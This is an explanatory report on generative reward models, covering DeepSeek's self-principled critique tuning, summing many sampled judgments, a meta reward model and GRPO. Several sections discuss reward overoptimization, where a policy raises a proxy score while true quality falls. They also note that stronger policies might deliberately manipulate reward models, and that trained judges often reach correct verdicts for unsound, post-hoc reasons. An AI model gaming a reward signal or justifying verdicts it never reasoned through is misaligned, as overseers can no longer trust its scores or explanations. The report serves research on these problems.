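# Generative reward models that sample many principles and critiques: accuracy gains and resistance to policy optimization

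## What is a generative reward model, and why sample it more than once?

A reward model scores another model's answers in place of human judgment. A generative reward model (GRM) is a language model that does this by writing a judgment in ordinary text, from which a program extracts a number. Developers use these numbers as rewards in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model, called the policy, shifts towards the kinds of answer that scored high. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a GRM from the Chinese company DeepSeek that becomes more accurate when it judges the same answers up to 32 times and a program adds up the scores.

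### Where the reward comes from

In a game such as Go, the rules determine the reward because they define winning and losing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation in the same formal terms as a game. The state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition appends that token to the text. These parts are all known exactly, but the reward has no obvious counterpart because a conversation has no rules that define a winning answer.

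For some questions a rule fills the gap. A program can compare the last line of an arithmetic solution with the known result, or run a piece of code against tests. Most requests are not like that. Someone wants a report summarised or a difficult email drafted, and as Liu and colleagues point out, the criteria in such domains are diverse and often no reference answer exists. What people can do is say which of two answers they prefer. So developers collect comparisons and train a reward model to predict them, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the gap between their scores:

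$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point gap means the higher-scored response has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

Labs now also prompt strong language models to score answers without training them specifically for the task. This report calls any language model that scores or compares answers a judge, whether or not it was trained to do so. *EvoRS* (2026), a paper on rewards for open-ended tasks, lists both judges and GRMs as the source of reward where nobody can verify quality directly.

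### Three kinds of output, two ways of scoring

Liu and colleagues sort reward models by their output. A scalar model returns only a number. Developers build one by attaching a small output layer to a language model, which then produces a score in a single pass through the network. A semi-scalar model returns text and a number. For instance, the model in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024) first writes a critique of the answer, then computes a score from the answer and the critique together. This raised its accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench by 4.65 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter base model and by 5.84 with a 70-billion-parameter one. A generative model returns only text, which includes the score.

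*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, uses the same three classes, while *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses two, numeric and generative. The boundaries between classes are slightly blurred. For example, if a program uses the probability a judge assigned to the word it wrote, instead of the word itself, Liu and colleagues count the result as semi-scalar.

One of their own examples shows what a GRM produces. A user had asked for a table of promising cryptocurrencies under a dollar and then complained that the prices were wrong. One answer admitted that it had no live data and explained how to look prices up. The other apologised and listed new prices. DeepSeek's GRM wrote six criteria for this query, with weights: 30% for accurate real-time prices, 20% for guidance on analysis, 15% each for updating the table and for clarity, 10% each for a risk warning and for pointing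 to resources. It then compared the answers on these criteria and gave them 7 and 5. The criteria are the principles, the comparison is the critique, and one complete sample of principles, critique and scores is a judgment. (The benchmark's label favours the answer with the new prices, so this counts as an error. A reader might dispute the label, since an assistant without live data has probably invented them. But the GRM had credited that answer with accurate prices, which it had no means of checking.)

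Reward models also differ in how they score answers. A pointwise model gives each answer its own score, in DeepSeek's case a whole number from 1 to 10, while a pairwise model picks the better of two answers. A pairwise model cannot judge a single answer and needs extra steps to rank more than two. Pointwise scores fit reinforcement learning more directly, because it needs a number for every answer. Wu defines pointwise scoring as scoring each answer independently, whereas DeepSeek's pointwise GRM takes all the answers to a query in one prompt, so each score can depend on the other answers.

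### Why a second sample can help

A scalar reward model gives the same query and answer the same score every time, so averaging 32 runs produces the same score as one run, including any error.

A GRM generates its judgment token by token, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same answers can produce different principles, weights, critiques and scores. Suppose that on some question a GRM scores the better answer higher in 70% of its judgments. The majority of three independent judgments is then right 78% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as more judgments are added. On a question where the GRM scores the better answer higher only 30% of the time, the majority of three is right only 22% of the time. Repeated sampling therefore reduces sampling noise, the error that varies between judgments, but not the shared error that recurs in all of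 them.

Liu and colleagues further suggest that each principle represents one perspective on the answers, so a larger collection of principles covers more of what people care about. Summing many judgments also separates answers that would often tie if each received a single whole-number score from 1 to 10.

Semi-scalar models gain little from repeated sampling. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt the Critique-out-Loud model and averaged eight samples, its average benchmark accuracy rose by 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 for DeepSeek's GRM. The critiques varied a lot between samples, but the final scores barely changed. DeepSeek's gain also depends on its two-stage training procedure, self-principled critique tuning.

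A GRM uses more computation than a scalar model. The scalar model needs one pass per answer, while a GRM writes several paragraphs for every judgment. Liu and colleagues concede that this limits large-scale use in reinforcement learning, though running eight judgments in parallel adds little waiting time.

### Putting the scores to work: best-of-n and GRPO

The simplest use of a reward model changes no weights. In best-of-n selection the policy writes n answers to a query and the system keeps the one with the highest score. (The letter n counts answers. The number of judgments of the same answers is k, and the two are easy to mix up, since both involve sampling a model many times.)

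Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the policy writes a group of G answers, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer *i*, $\bar{r}$ the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the answer gets that same advantage. The update makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. A clipping rule limits how much any single update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network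 about as large as the policy to estimate the baseline. In GRPO the group mean does that job.

Hugging Face's course material gives an example with eight answers to an arithmetic problem, four right (reward 1) and four wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.53, so normalizing gives the right answers +0.94 and the wrong ones −0.94. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. Some recent work on open-ended tasks uses groups of only eight. *MatrixReward* (2026), for example, trains an 8-billion-parameter policy this way, with a larger language model as the judge.

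Subtracting the group's mean score cancels any error common to the whole group, so it doesn't matter if the judge scores all eight answers two points too low. But dividing by the standard deviation turns small accidental differences into large updates when the scores are close together, as they often will be for competent answers on a ten-point scale. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but the judge gives seven of them a 7 and one, by luck, an 8. The standard deviation is only 0.35, so the lucky answer gets an advantage of about +2.5, well over twice what a correct answer earned in the arithmetic example. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* describes two variants of GRPO that treat this step differently. Dr. GRPO drops the division, and DAPO discards any group whose standard deviation is zero.

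*DeepSeekMath* also warns that, as training proceeds, the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the policy. It therefore kept retraining the reward model on fresh answers from the policy, mixed with 10% of older data.

### What happens when a policy pushes on an imperfect score

Most later work on this problem builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which tested how far one can optimize against a reward model before real quality suffers. Having people re-score the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and treated its scores as the true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller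 scalar reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

They then optimized a policy against one small model at a time, by best-of-n or by PPO. They tracked the small model's score, called the proxy reward, and the large model's score, called the gold reward, which the optimization did not use. At first both rose. Later the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward stalled and then fell. They called this overoptimization.

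To measure how hard they had pushed, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, which is the average log ratio of the probabilities the two assign to the optimized policy's answers. For best-of-n it has a closed form, log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 answers amounts to about 6 units. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward follows

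$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with α and β fitted separately for each method and each proxy. In both curves α sets how quickly the gold reward climbs and β how quickly the climb gives out. The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at d = α/β, beyond which the chosen answers are worse than the policy's unselected ones. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and bends down more gently. (It cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.) The best-of-n formula passed a real test: Gao and colleagues settled on it with data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000.

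One query from the experiment asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers by proxy reward was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a decent answer about potholes. Results for single queries are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many queries.

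Gao and colleagues separate two main causes. If the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent random error, then picking the highest proxy reward partly picks lucky errors. The gold reward then rises more slowly than the proxy, but for well-behaved errors it still rises, in proportion to

$$\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

This cause cannot make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the answers moving away from those the proxy was trained to score. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

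Judging each answer more times reduces the part of the error term that comes from sampling noise, but it does not correct a mistaken bias toward longer answers that all the judgments share.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they held up better under optimization, and more preference data also helped. Larger policies did not overoptimize more. A penalty on KL divergence, the standard safeguard, acted only like early stopping and did not increase the gold reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues also cautioned that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that can. That caveat matters more after four years of progress.

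The pattern has held up elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train a policy straight from preference data with no separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

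$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K the KL divergence allowed. Past a certain distance, then, only more preference data helps, and it helps slowly. They optimized by best-of-n and by reweighting a fixed pool of answers, and did not train a policy.

The proxies in both the 2022 and the 2026 experiments were scalar models. A GRM that combines many judgments is a different sort of proxy, and the evidence for its quality usually comes from benchmarks such as RewardBench, which present a query with a fixed set of answers and count how often the model picks the best one. The model's scores don't affect those answers, but in training, each update moves the policy towards whatever scored well in the last round, so the GRM soon has to score answers that its own earlier scores helped produce. *RARE* (2026), which rewrites scoring criteria during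 training, was motivated by one form of this problem, in which fixed criteria stop distinguishing between answers as the policy's output changes. Combining many judgments makes a GRM more accurate on fixed answers, and the rest of this report examines whether it also makes the GRM safer to optimize against.

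## How does self-principled critique tuning train a model to write its own criteria?

Before training, Liu and colleagues tested whether written principles help a model judge answers. They used paired answers from Chat Hard, the difficult conversation questions in RewardBench, and from the IFEval part of the benchmark PPE, whose questions contain instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote principles and then scores for each pair, four times. The team kept only the principles whose scores favored the answer the benchmark labeled as better. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B, Google's open model with 27 billion parameters, then judged the pairs without principles, with principles they had written themselves, and with the filtered principles.

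| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | none | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that self-written principles barely help and filtered ones help a lot. The first half is true of GPT-4o, and of both models on IFEval, but Gemma gained almost five points on Chat Hard from principles it wrote itself. (A judge that guesses gets 50% on IFEval, so none of the figures in that column is impressive.)

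The filtered results are best read as a rough target, because the same labels were used to select the principles and to score the judge. They suggest that GPT-4o already wrote useful principles some of the time, and that a judge that wrote them reliably would gain a few points. The filter can't work on a new query, which has no label. Self-principled critique tuning (SPCT) instead uses the labels during training, so that the GRM learns to write principles that lead to the right winner.

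### What the model writes

In DeepSeek's design the GRM writes its principles *p* from the query *x* and the answers *y*, and then bases the critique *C* on all three:

$$\{p_i\}_{i=1}^{m} \sim p_\theta\big(x, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{n}\big), \qquad C \sim r_\theta\big(x, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{n}, \{p_i\}_{i=1}^{m}\big)$$

Because θ is shared, one network writes both the principles and the critiques. The GRM has the answers as input when it writes the principles, so it can choose criteria on which those answers differ. It could also choose criteria that suit an answer it already favours, and the procedure does not distinguish between the two cases.

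The GRM starts from four general criteria that people wrote into DeepSeek's prompt: instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. Each has four scoring bands (9–10, 6–8, 3–5 and 1–2 points) and an example. For instance, an answer that gives one example when the user asked for three belongs in the 6–8 band for adherence. The prompt then instructs the GRM to state further criteria specific to the query, with weights, compare the answers, and put one overall score per answer in a box.

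One published judgment concerns a student who wanted an expansive review for a behavioural neuroscience exam, with analogies or metaphors. Both answers covered much the same ground, and both compared the brain to a city. The GRM wrote these principles:

- depth of analogies and metaphors, 30%
- comprehensiveness of the core information, 30%
- clarity and organization, 20%
- engagement and appeal, 20%

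Its critique described both answers as comprehensive and clear, but rated the second answer's metaphors as deeper and more creative, and gave the first answer 8 and the second 9. The second answer is also the one labelled better in the benchmark. A scalar reward model that DeepSeek built from the same base model scored the first answer higher, at 0.47 to 0.32.

The criterion about metaphors comes from the student's request, and no general list would include it. The weights are only text. They may influence a score, but no program uses them to calculate it. In another published judgment, about two JavaScript functions, the GRM assigned 40% to correctness and 20% each to three other points. It then rated both functions on the four general criteria from the prompt instead, and gave each a final score of 8.

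In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write the full list of principles once, and a model criticises answers against that list, whatever the query. Liu and colleagues object that such lists are limited in scope, possibly biased and inflexible. Under SPCT, people write only the general criteria, and the GRM adds the rest for each judgment. People therefore can't read and dispute the added criteria before training begins, as they could with a fixed list, and can only inspect samples of what the GRM has already written.

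### Rejective fine-tuning

Training starts from the pretrained version of Gemma-2-27B, which predicts text but has not been trained to follow instructions. The first stage therefore consists mostly of general instruction data from DeepSeek's own collection, which makes up 1.07 million of its roughly 1.25 million examples. The other 186,000 are judgments, and the stage is named after how DeepSeek selected them.

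The team started with preference data, which consisted of queries with one or more answers and a label for the best. The data came from internal sources and public datasets such as UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2-Preference and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. A larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote three judgments for each item. The team discarded every judgment that gave the top score to the wrong answer. If all three judgments were right, they discarded the item as too easy.

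This filtering concentrates the data on items that V2.5 judges correctly only some of the time. If V2.5 is right with probability *p* on each attempt, an item is kept when one or two of the three attempts are right, which has probability 3*p*(1 − *p*). That is 75% when *p* is 0.5 and 27% when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9.

At the hard end, three wrong judgments leave nothing to train on. To cover such items, the team added hinted sampling, in which the prompt names the best answer and V2.5 writes a single judgment. The judgment stays in the data if its scores agree with the label. (For HelpSteer2 items the hint also included how strongly people had preferred the better answer.)

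Liu and colleagues noticed that the hints sometimes led to critiques that took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. A judge normally has to work through both solutions to find out which is correct, but a model that has been told the winner can skip the algebra and still write a critique that reaches the right verdict. Fine-tuning on these critiques then teaches the GRM to skip the work on queries without a hint, where its verdict will often be a guess.

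The hinted judgments still improved the fine-tuned model's overall score. Liu and colleagues calculate this score as the average accuracy over four benchmark results (RewardBench, the two halves of PPE, and RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness). The model scored 68.8 when trained on both kinds of judgment, 68.0 without the hinted ones, and 67.4 without the unhinted ones. Removing the general instruction data caused the largest drop, to 63.3.

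### Reinforcement learning with a reward of plus or minus one

The second stage uses GRPO, but here the GRM is the model in training. The "question" is a query together with its answers, and the group consists of four judgments that the GRM writes about them. The data are 237,000 items from the same preference datasets, without those that a smaller DeepSeek model had judged correctly three times out of three. A rule sets the reward for each judgment:

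$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the best answer's score is higher than every other answer's score} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A tie counts as a failure, so the JavaScript judgment with its two 8s would have received −1. When there is only one answer to judge, the GRM receives +1 if it outputs 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one. DeepSeek used only questions with checkable solutions for these single-answer cases.

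If one of the four judgments is right, its GRPO advantage is +1.5 and the others get −0.5. If two are right, the advantages are +0.87 and −0.87. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the GRM learns nothing from the item. This happens with probability *p*⁴ + (1 − *p*)⁴, where *p* is now the GRM's own chance of a right judgment, which is 12.5% at *p* = 0.5 and about two thirds at *p* = 0.9. Easy items and very hard ones therefore mostly waste computation, and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning has no equivalent of the hint for the very hard ones.

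*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes some of the failed groups usable. A second model lists the points that one of the failed critiques missed or got wrong, and the GRM writes a new judgment using that list. The list does not include the right answer, so the GRM cannot simply flip its verdict. If the new judgment is correct, it replaces the failed one, and the group then contains both correct and incorrect judgments. Without this step, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 fell from 59.9% to 55.7%, though on six other benchmarks it changed by about a point or less.

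Unlike with R1, its earlier reasoning model, DeepSeek gave no reward for correct formatting and relied on GRPO's KL penalty to keep the three-part judgment intact. The team tried penalty weights of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08 and found 0.08 the most stable. When the weight was too small, the GRM tended to collapse on some parts of the benchmarks, such as ordinary chat in RewardBench and harmlessness in RMB, and became biased towards other domains. A reward that only counts correct rankings over a mixed dataset allows this, because a gain in one domain can offset a loss in another. Since 0.08 was the largest weight they tried, a stronger penalty might have worked better.

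Both stages ran for 900 steps on 128 Nvidia A100 processors. Fine-tuning took 19.2 hours and reinforcement learning took 15.6, for a total of about 4,450 processor-hours. DeepSeek lacked the resources to do the same for its larger models, which have 236 and 671 billion parameters. It gave those models a reduced fine-tuning stage with 50,000 filtered judgments and no reinforcement learning, so their results aren't evidence of what SPCT does at that size.

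### What each stage added

Liu and colleagues also trained versions of the 27-billion-parameter model with parts of the procedure left out. These are the overall scores, with the model always choosing its most likely next token:

| Training after the general instruction data | Overall score |
|---|---|
| nothing further | 66.1 |
| filtered judgments only | 68.8 |
| reinforcement learning only | 68.7 |
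| filtered judgments, then reinforcement learning | 69.9 |

Reinforcement learning alone added 2.6 points and the filtered judgments alone added 2.7, but the two together added only 3.8, so their benefits partly overlap. Liu and colleagues were surprised by the third row, where a model trained with a signal of +1 or −1, and no example judgments from V2.5, judged about as well as one trained on 186,000 of them. Principles also account for a good part of the final score, which drops to 67.5 when the GRM doesn't write any.

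The 1.1-point gain from reinforcement learning after fine-tuning was uneven. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions rose from 79.2% to 83.8%, and the judgments there became longer, while accuracy on its ordinary chat questions slipped from 94.7% to 94.1%. Shortcuts had been most common in the hinted critiques on reasoning tasks, so this pattern fits the argument that a GRM needs practice on its own judgments to unlearn them. But accuracy barely improved on the checkable half of PPE, which includes mathematics, science and code, going from 59.6% to 59.8%. A GRM that had learned to check solutions properly would probably have improved more.

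Removing the MATH pairs from training lowered the score on RewardBench's reasoning questions by only 1.3 points, but lowered it by 7.9 on Chat Hard. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the training generalises beyond its own subject matter. That seems reasonable, although they don't explain why the MATH pairs helped more with conversation than with reasoning.

The results in the table are for a model that always picks the most likely token, but a GRM samples its judgments at random when many are to be combined. With one sampled judgment, the fine-tuned model scored 67.8 and the fully trained one 67.9. The advantage of the second stage reappeared only when several judgments were combined by vote.

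### Giving the principles to another judge

Liu and colleagues repeated their opening experiment with the finished GRM. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.1% on Chat Hard and from 56.0% to 58.3% on IFEval when it judged with principles that the GRM had written. That is slightly better than it did with the filtered principles, and the GRM's principles did not have to be selected using the test labels. The filtered GPT-4o principles made the GRM worse, lowering its accuracy from 78.3% to 77.0% on Chat Hard and from 59.8% to 58.5% on IFEval.

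This result is the best evidence that SPCT improves the principles themselves and not just the verdicts, because GPT-4o had to do its own judging. But the principles could also have helped by passing on the GRM's opinion of the answers. The GRM writes them after reading the answers, and it judges these two sets somewhat better than GPT-4o does. For example, a list might give 40% of the weight to the one thing the better answer does well. Having the GRM write principles from the query alone, or from the query and a different pair of answers, could separate the two explanations.

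### What the reward leaves unchecked

The reward in the second stage depends only on the final ranking. Suppose the GRM writes two judgments of the same pair. In one, it works through both calculations and finds an error in the first answer. In the other, it prefers the second answer for its neat bullet points. Both rankings are correct, so both judgments receive +1 and the same advantage, and the update reinforces both.

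Over many items, real checking should produce more correct rankings than favouring answers with bullet points, so the reward favours sound critiques to the extent that they lead to better verdicts. When a superficial cue works nearly as well, the reward does not favour sound critiques. Li and colleagues argue that this is a bigger problem for judges than for models that solve mathematics problems, because a wrong derivation rarely ends in the right number, while a judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by chance. They count DeepSeek's GRM among the models whose training has this weakness.

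*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge reaches the right verdict for unsound reasons, which it calls spurious correctness. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each labelled pair, then decided whether the judge's reasons matched it. After Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained with a reward for the correct verdict only, its accuracy on the dataset HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Verdicts that were right for sound reasons therefore fell from 44.5% of all cases to 40.1%. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not show the pattern clearly. Its share of unsound reasons fell by about a point on HelpSteer3 and rose by one or two points on two other benchmarks.

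A pair of answers may have more than one good reason behind its label, and a judge arguably shouldn't lose credit for giving a different one from the reference. Lai and colleagues accept this in principle. They reply that the strongest judges rarely fail the test, so good judges seem to converge on the same reasons. GPT-5 with reasoning, for example, had unsound reasons in 11.7% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. The reply is less convincing because the references came from a model of the same class.

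Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, avoided that difficulty by starting from reasons that people had written. They split each person's explanation into separate points and counted how many of them a judge's own list recovered. Training with GRPO and a reward for the verdict alone lowered the share of points recovered from 25.1% to 21.1%, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on a separate set of creative writing examples. The share of listed reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model often decides on a winner first and then justifies the choice. The hint in DeepSeek's first stage encourages a model to do the same.

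The critique in the neuroscience judgment describes the second answer's metaphors as deeper and more creative, but it doesn't quote or name any. This makes it hard to tell from outside whether the GRM compared the metaphors, and the judgment would have earned +1 either way.

None of these three groups ran the measurement on DeepSeek's GRM, so the size of the problem in that model is unknown. The strong KL penalty and the need to give each answer its own score may have limited it. Liu and colleagues examined ten of the GRM's errors from each benchmark by hand and found that the principles were mostly correct and the critiques were at fault, typically on tasks that involve counting, pattern matching or expert knowledge. Badly balanced weights were sometimes the cause. But they looked only at wrong verdicts, and the reward misses flaws behind correct ones. DeepSeek's meta reward model doesn't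 address this either, since its training labels also record only whether the ranking was correct.

Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict helps. When Lai and colleagues gave a reward only if both were right, the share of unsound reasons in Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 dropped to 29.2% and accuracy rose slightly further, to 76.3%. In Li and colleagues' experiments with a 12-billion-parameter model, 17.1% of correct verdicts came with unreliable critiques when the critique counted towards the reward, compared with 25.8% when it did not. But this approach requires reference reasons from either people, which is expensive, or a stronger model. SPCT needs only a label for the best answer, which any preference dataset already has. The ranking check is still necessary, because when Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasons alone, the model produced verdicts that contradicted its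 own reasoning.

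## How are many judgments combined into one reward?

DeepSeek combines judgments by adding up their scores. A program shuffles the answers to a query, the GRM writes one judgment of them, and the program matches each score to its answer. After *k* rounds the total for answer *i* is

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

where $S_{i,j}$ is the whole number from 1 to 10 that answer *i* got in judgment *j*. The highest total marks the best answer, and in reinforcement learning the total would serve as the reward. Using the average instead of the total would make no difference to GRPO, whose normalization cancels the factor *k*.

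Language models often favour an answer for its place in the prompt, so the answers are shuffled before each judgment. If the GRM always read them in the same order, that preference would recur in all *k* judgments and remain in their sum. Random order spreads the advantage over all the answers, which turns most of this shared error into sampling noise. The balance is only approximate. In 32 shuffles of a pair, an answer comes first 16 times on average, but 13 or 19 would not be unusual. *Open Rubric System* (2026) avoids the imbalance by having its judge compare each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts differ.

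### Why a total is finer than a score

A single judgment has only ten possible scores. The total of *k* judgments can take 9*k* + 1 values, which is 73 for eight judgments and 289 for 32. Coarse scores produce ties, and a best-of-n selector can only guess between tied answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a pointwise judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same one in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. Scores spread evenly over 20 values would have tied about 5% of the time, so most scores probably fell on a few values. Comparing the two answers directly cut the ties to 3.9%.

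Summing the scores from many judgments can break ties when the scores vary from one judgment to the next. Suppose a GRM's judgments are independent, and it gives one answer an 8 in 60% of them and a 7 in the rest, and a slightly worse answer an 8 in 40% and a 7 in the rest. A single judgment of each answer ties them 48% of the time and puts the better one ahead only 36% of the time. After 32 judgments of each, the better answer has the higher total about 93% of the time. But if the GRM gives both answers an 8 in every judgment, both totals are 256 and the answers stay tied.

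Totals also separate answers that are equally good. Two answers that each get an 8 in 60% of judgments tie in 52% of single judgments, but in only about 10% of totals of 32 judgments. In the rest, one answer leads by a few points through luck, and a training algorithm that uses only the totals cannot distinguish that lead from a real one.

### The meta reward model

Some of the *k* judgments will be poor, and a plain sum counts them all. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a meta reward model, which rates each judgment by how likely it is to have ranked the answers correctly. It is a scalar model built on Gemma-2-27B, the same base as the GRM. The label *c* for a judgment is 1 if it passes the ranking test from SPCT's second stage and 0 if it fails. With *m* for the model's output, training minimizes the binary cross-entropy

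$$\mathcal{L} = -c \log \sigma(m) - (1-c)\log\big(1-\sigma(m)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The first term applies only to correct judgments and shrinks as *m* rises, while the second applies only to incorrect judgments and shrinks as *m* falls.

The meta model's training data include the unhinted judgments that DeepSeek-V2.5 generated for the first stage of SPCT. The team added three judgments per item from the finished GRM, because a meta model trained only on V2.5's judgments might misjudge the GRM's. The training data also needed enough examples of both correct and incorrect judgments.

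When scoring new answers, the system uses the meta model to rate all *k* judgments and adds up only the best-rated ones. By default it keeps half, or 16 of 32. Keeping 8 worked almost as well. Keeping only 1 worked less well, but still better than no filter.

The filter depends only on the order of the ratings, so it always keeps half of the judgments, even if all of them are right or all of them are wrong. It also loses some of the benefit of sampling, since noise averages out over 16 judgments instead of 32.

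The meta model can effectively decide a close vote, because predicting whether a ranking is correct requires estimating which answer is better. If the 32 judgments split evenly between two answers and the meta model rates one group higher, the program counts only that group and the outcome is unanimous. The meta model is also a scalar model, so it makes the same mistake every time it rates the same judgment. DeepSeek's results fit this explanation. Keeping one judgment out of 32 gave better results than plain voting on PPE's checkable questions and worse results on RMB. DeepSeek's ordinary scalar reward model likewise does better than the GRM on those PPE questions and worse on RMB.

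### A worked example

Liu and colleagues publish one case with three judgments and their meta scores. The user wants a JavaScript function that lists the first *n* + 1 terms of a sequence, counting from 0. Term 1 is 3. Each term at an even position *k* is 1 + *k*/2, and each later term at an odd position is the sum of the two terms before it and the one after it. For *n* = 3 the list should be 1, 3, 2, 8.

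The term after an odd position sits at an even position, so a program can compute it in advance as 1 + (*n* + 1)/2. Both answers do this with identical code, except that answer 1 also adds *n*. At position 3, answer 2 computes 3 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 8, while answer 1 computes 3 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 11. Answer 1 is wrong at every odd position from 3 onwards.

| Judgment | Shown first | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Meta score |
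|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | answer 1 | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| 2 | answer 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | answer 2 | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | | 20 | 27 | |
| Total without judgment 1 | | 12 | 19 | |

In the tied judgment the GRM found the error in answer 1, but then reported a similar error in answer 2 and quoted the correct expression as the mistake. In the other two judgments it called answer 2 correct and picked out the faulty expression in answer 1. It still valued the same bug differently, at 5 points and at 7. (Any reasonable test suite would have failed that function outright.)

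Answer 2 has the higher total, 27 to 20, which matches the label. Dropping the tied judgment changes the totals to 19 and 12, but the gap stays at 7 because a tie adds the same amount to both answers. The averages move further apart, from 9.0 and 6.7 to 9.5 and 6.0.

A probability cannot be −15.8, so the meta scores are presumably the raw outputs *m*. The formula above converts them to about a one in seven million chance of being correct for the tied judgment, and 79% and 84% for the other two. The extreme value for the tie may not show that the meta model followed the critique. A tie always counts as incorrect when there are two answers to compare, so the model could learn to reject ties from the scores alone. A harder test would be a judgment that has a plausible critique but clearly favors the wrong answer. The GRM saw answer 2 first in both of the successful judgments, but three judgments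 are too few to show whether the order mattered.

### Votes, averages and token probabilities

Many judges name a winner and give no scores. The usual way to combine their verdicts is a majority vote:

$$\hat{y}^* = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{I}(y = \hat{y}_j)$$

where $\hat{y}_j$ is the winner in judgment *j* and the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues object that the result may be biased, because no single judgment can be a tie, and that without scores the vote may miss subtle differences. A judge of this kind would have had to pick a winner even in the first Tribonacci judgment, where the GRM had found both functions equally flawed.

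Their point about subtle differences applies more to the majority rule than to voting in general, because a program could use the share of votes as the reward. A share of 20 votes out of 32 contains more information than the winner alone. Voting is also less sensitive to a single odd judgment than adding up points is. Suppose answer A beats answer B by 8 to 7 in five judgments and loses by 2 to 9 in a sixth. B wins on points, 44 to 42, although A won five judgments out of six. The sixth judgment may have identified a serious error that the other five missed, or it may be wrong about one. Neither rule can distinguish these cases, which is a good argument for rating judgments before combining them.

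Semi-scalar models combine judgments by averaging their numerical scores. A computed score can take any value, so even one critique yields a fine-grained score, but further critiques barely change it, as in results from the rebuilt Critique-out-Loud model.

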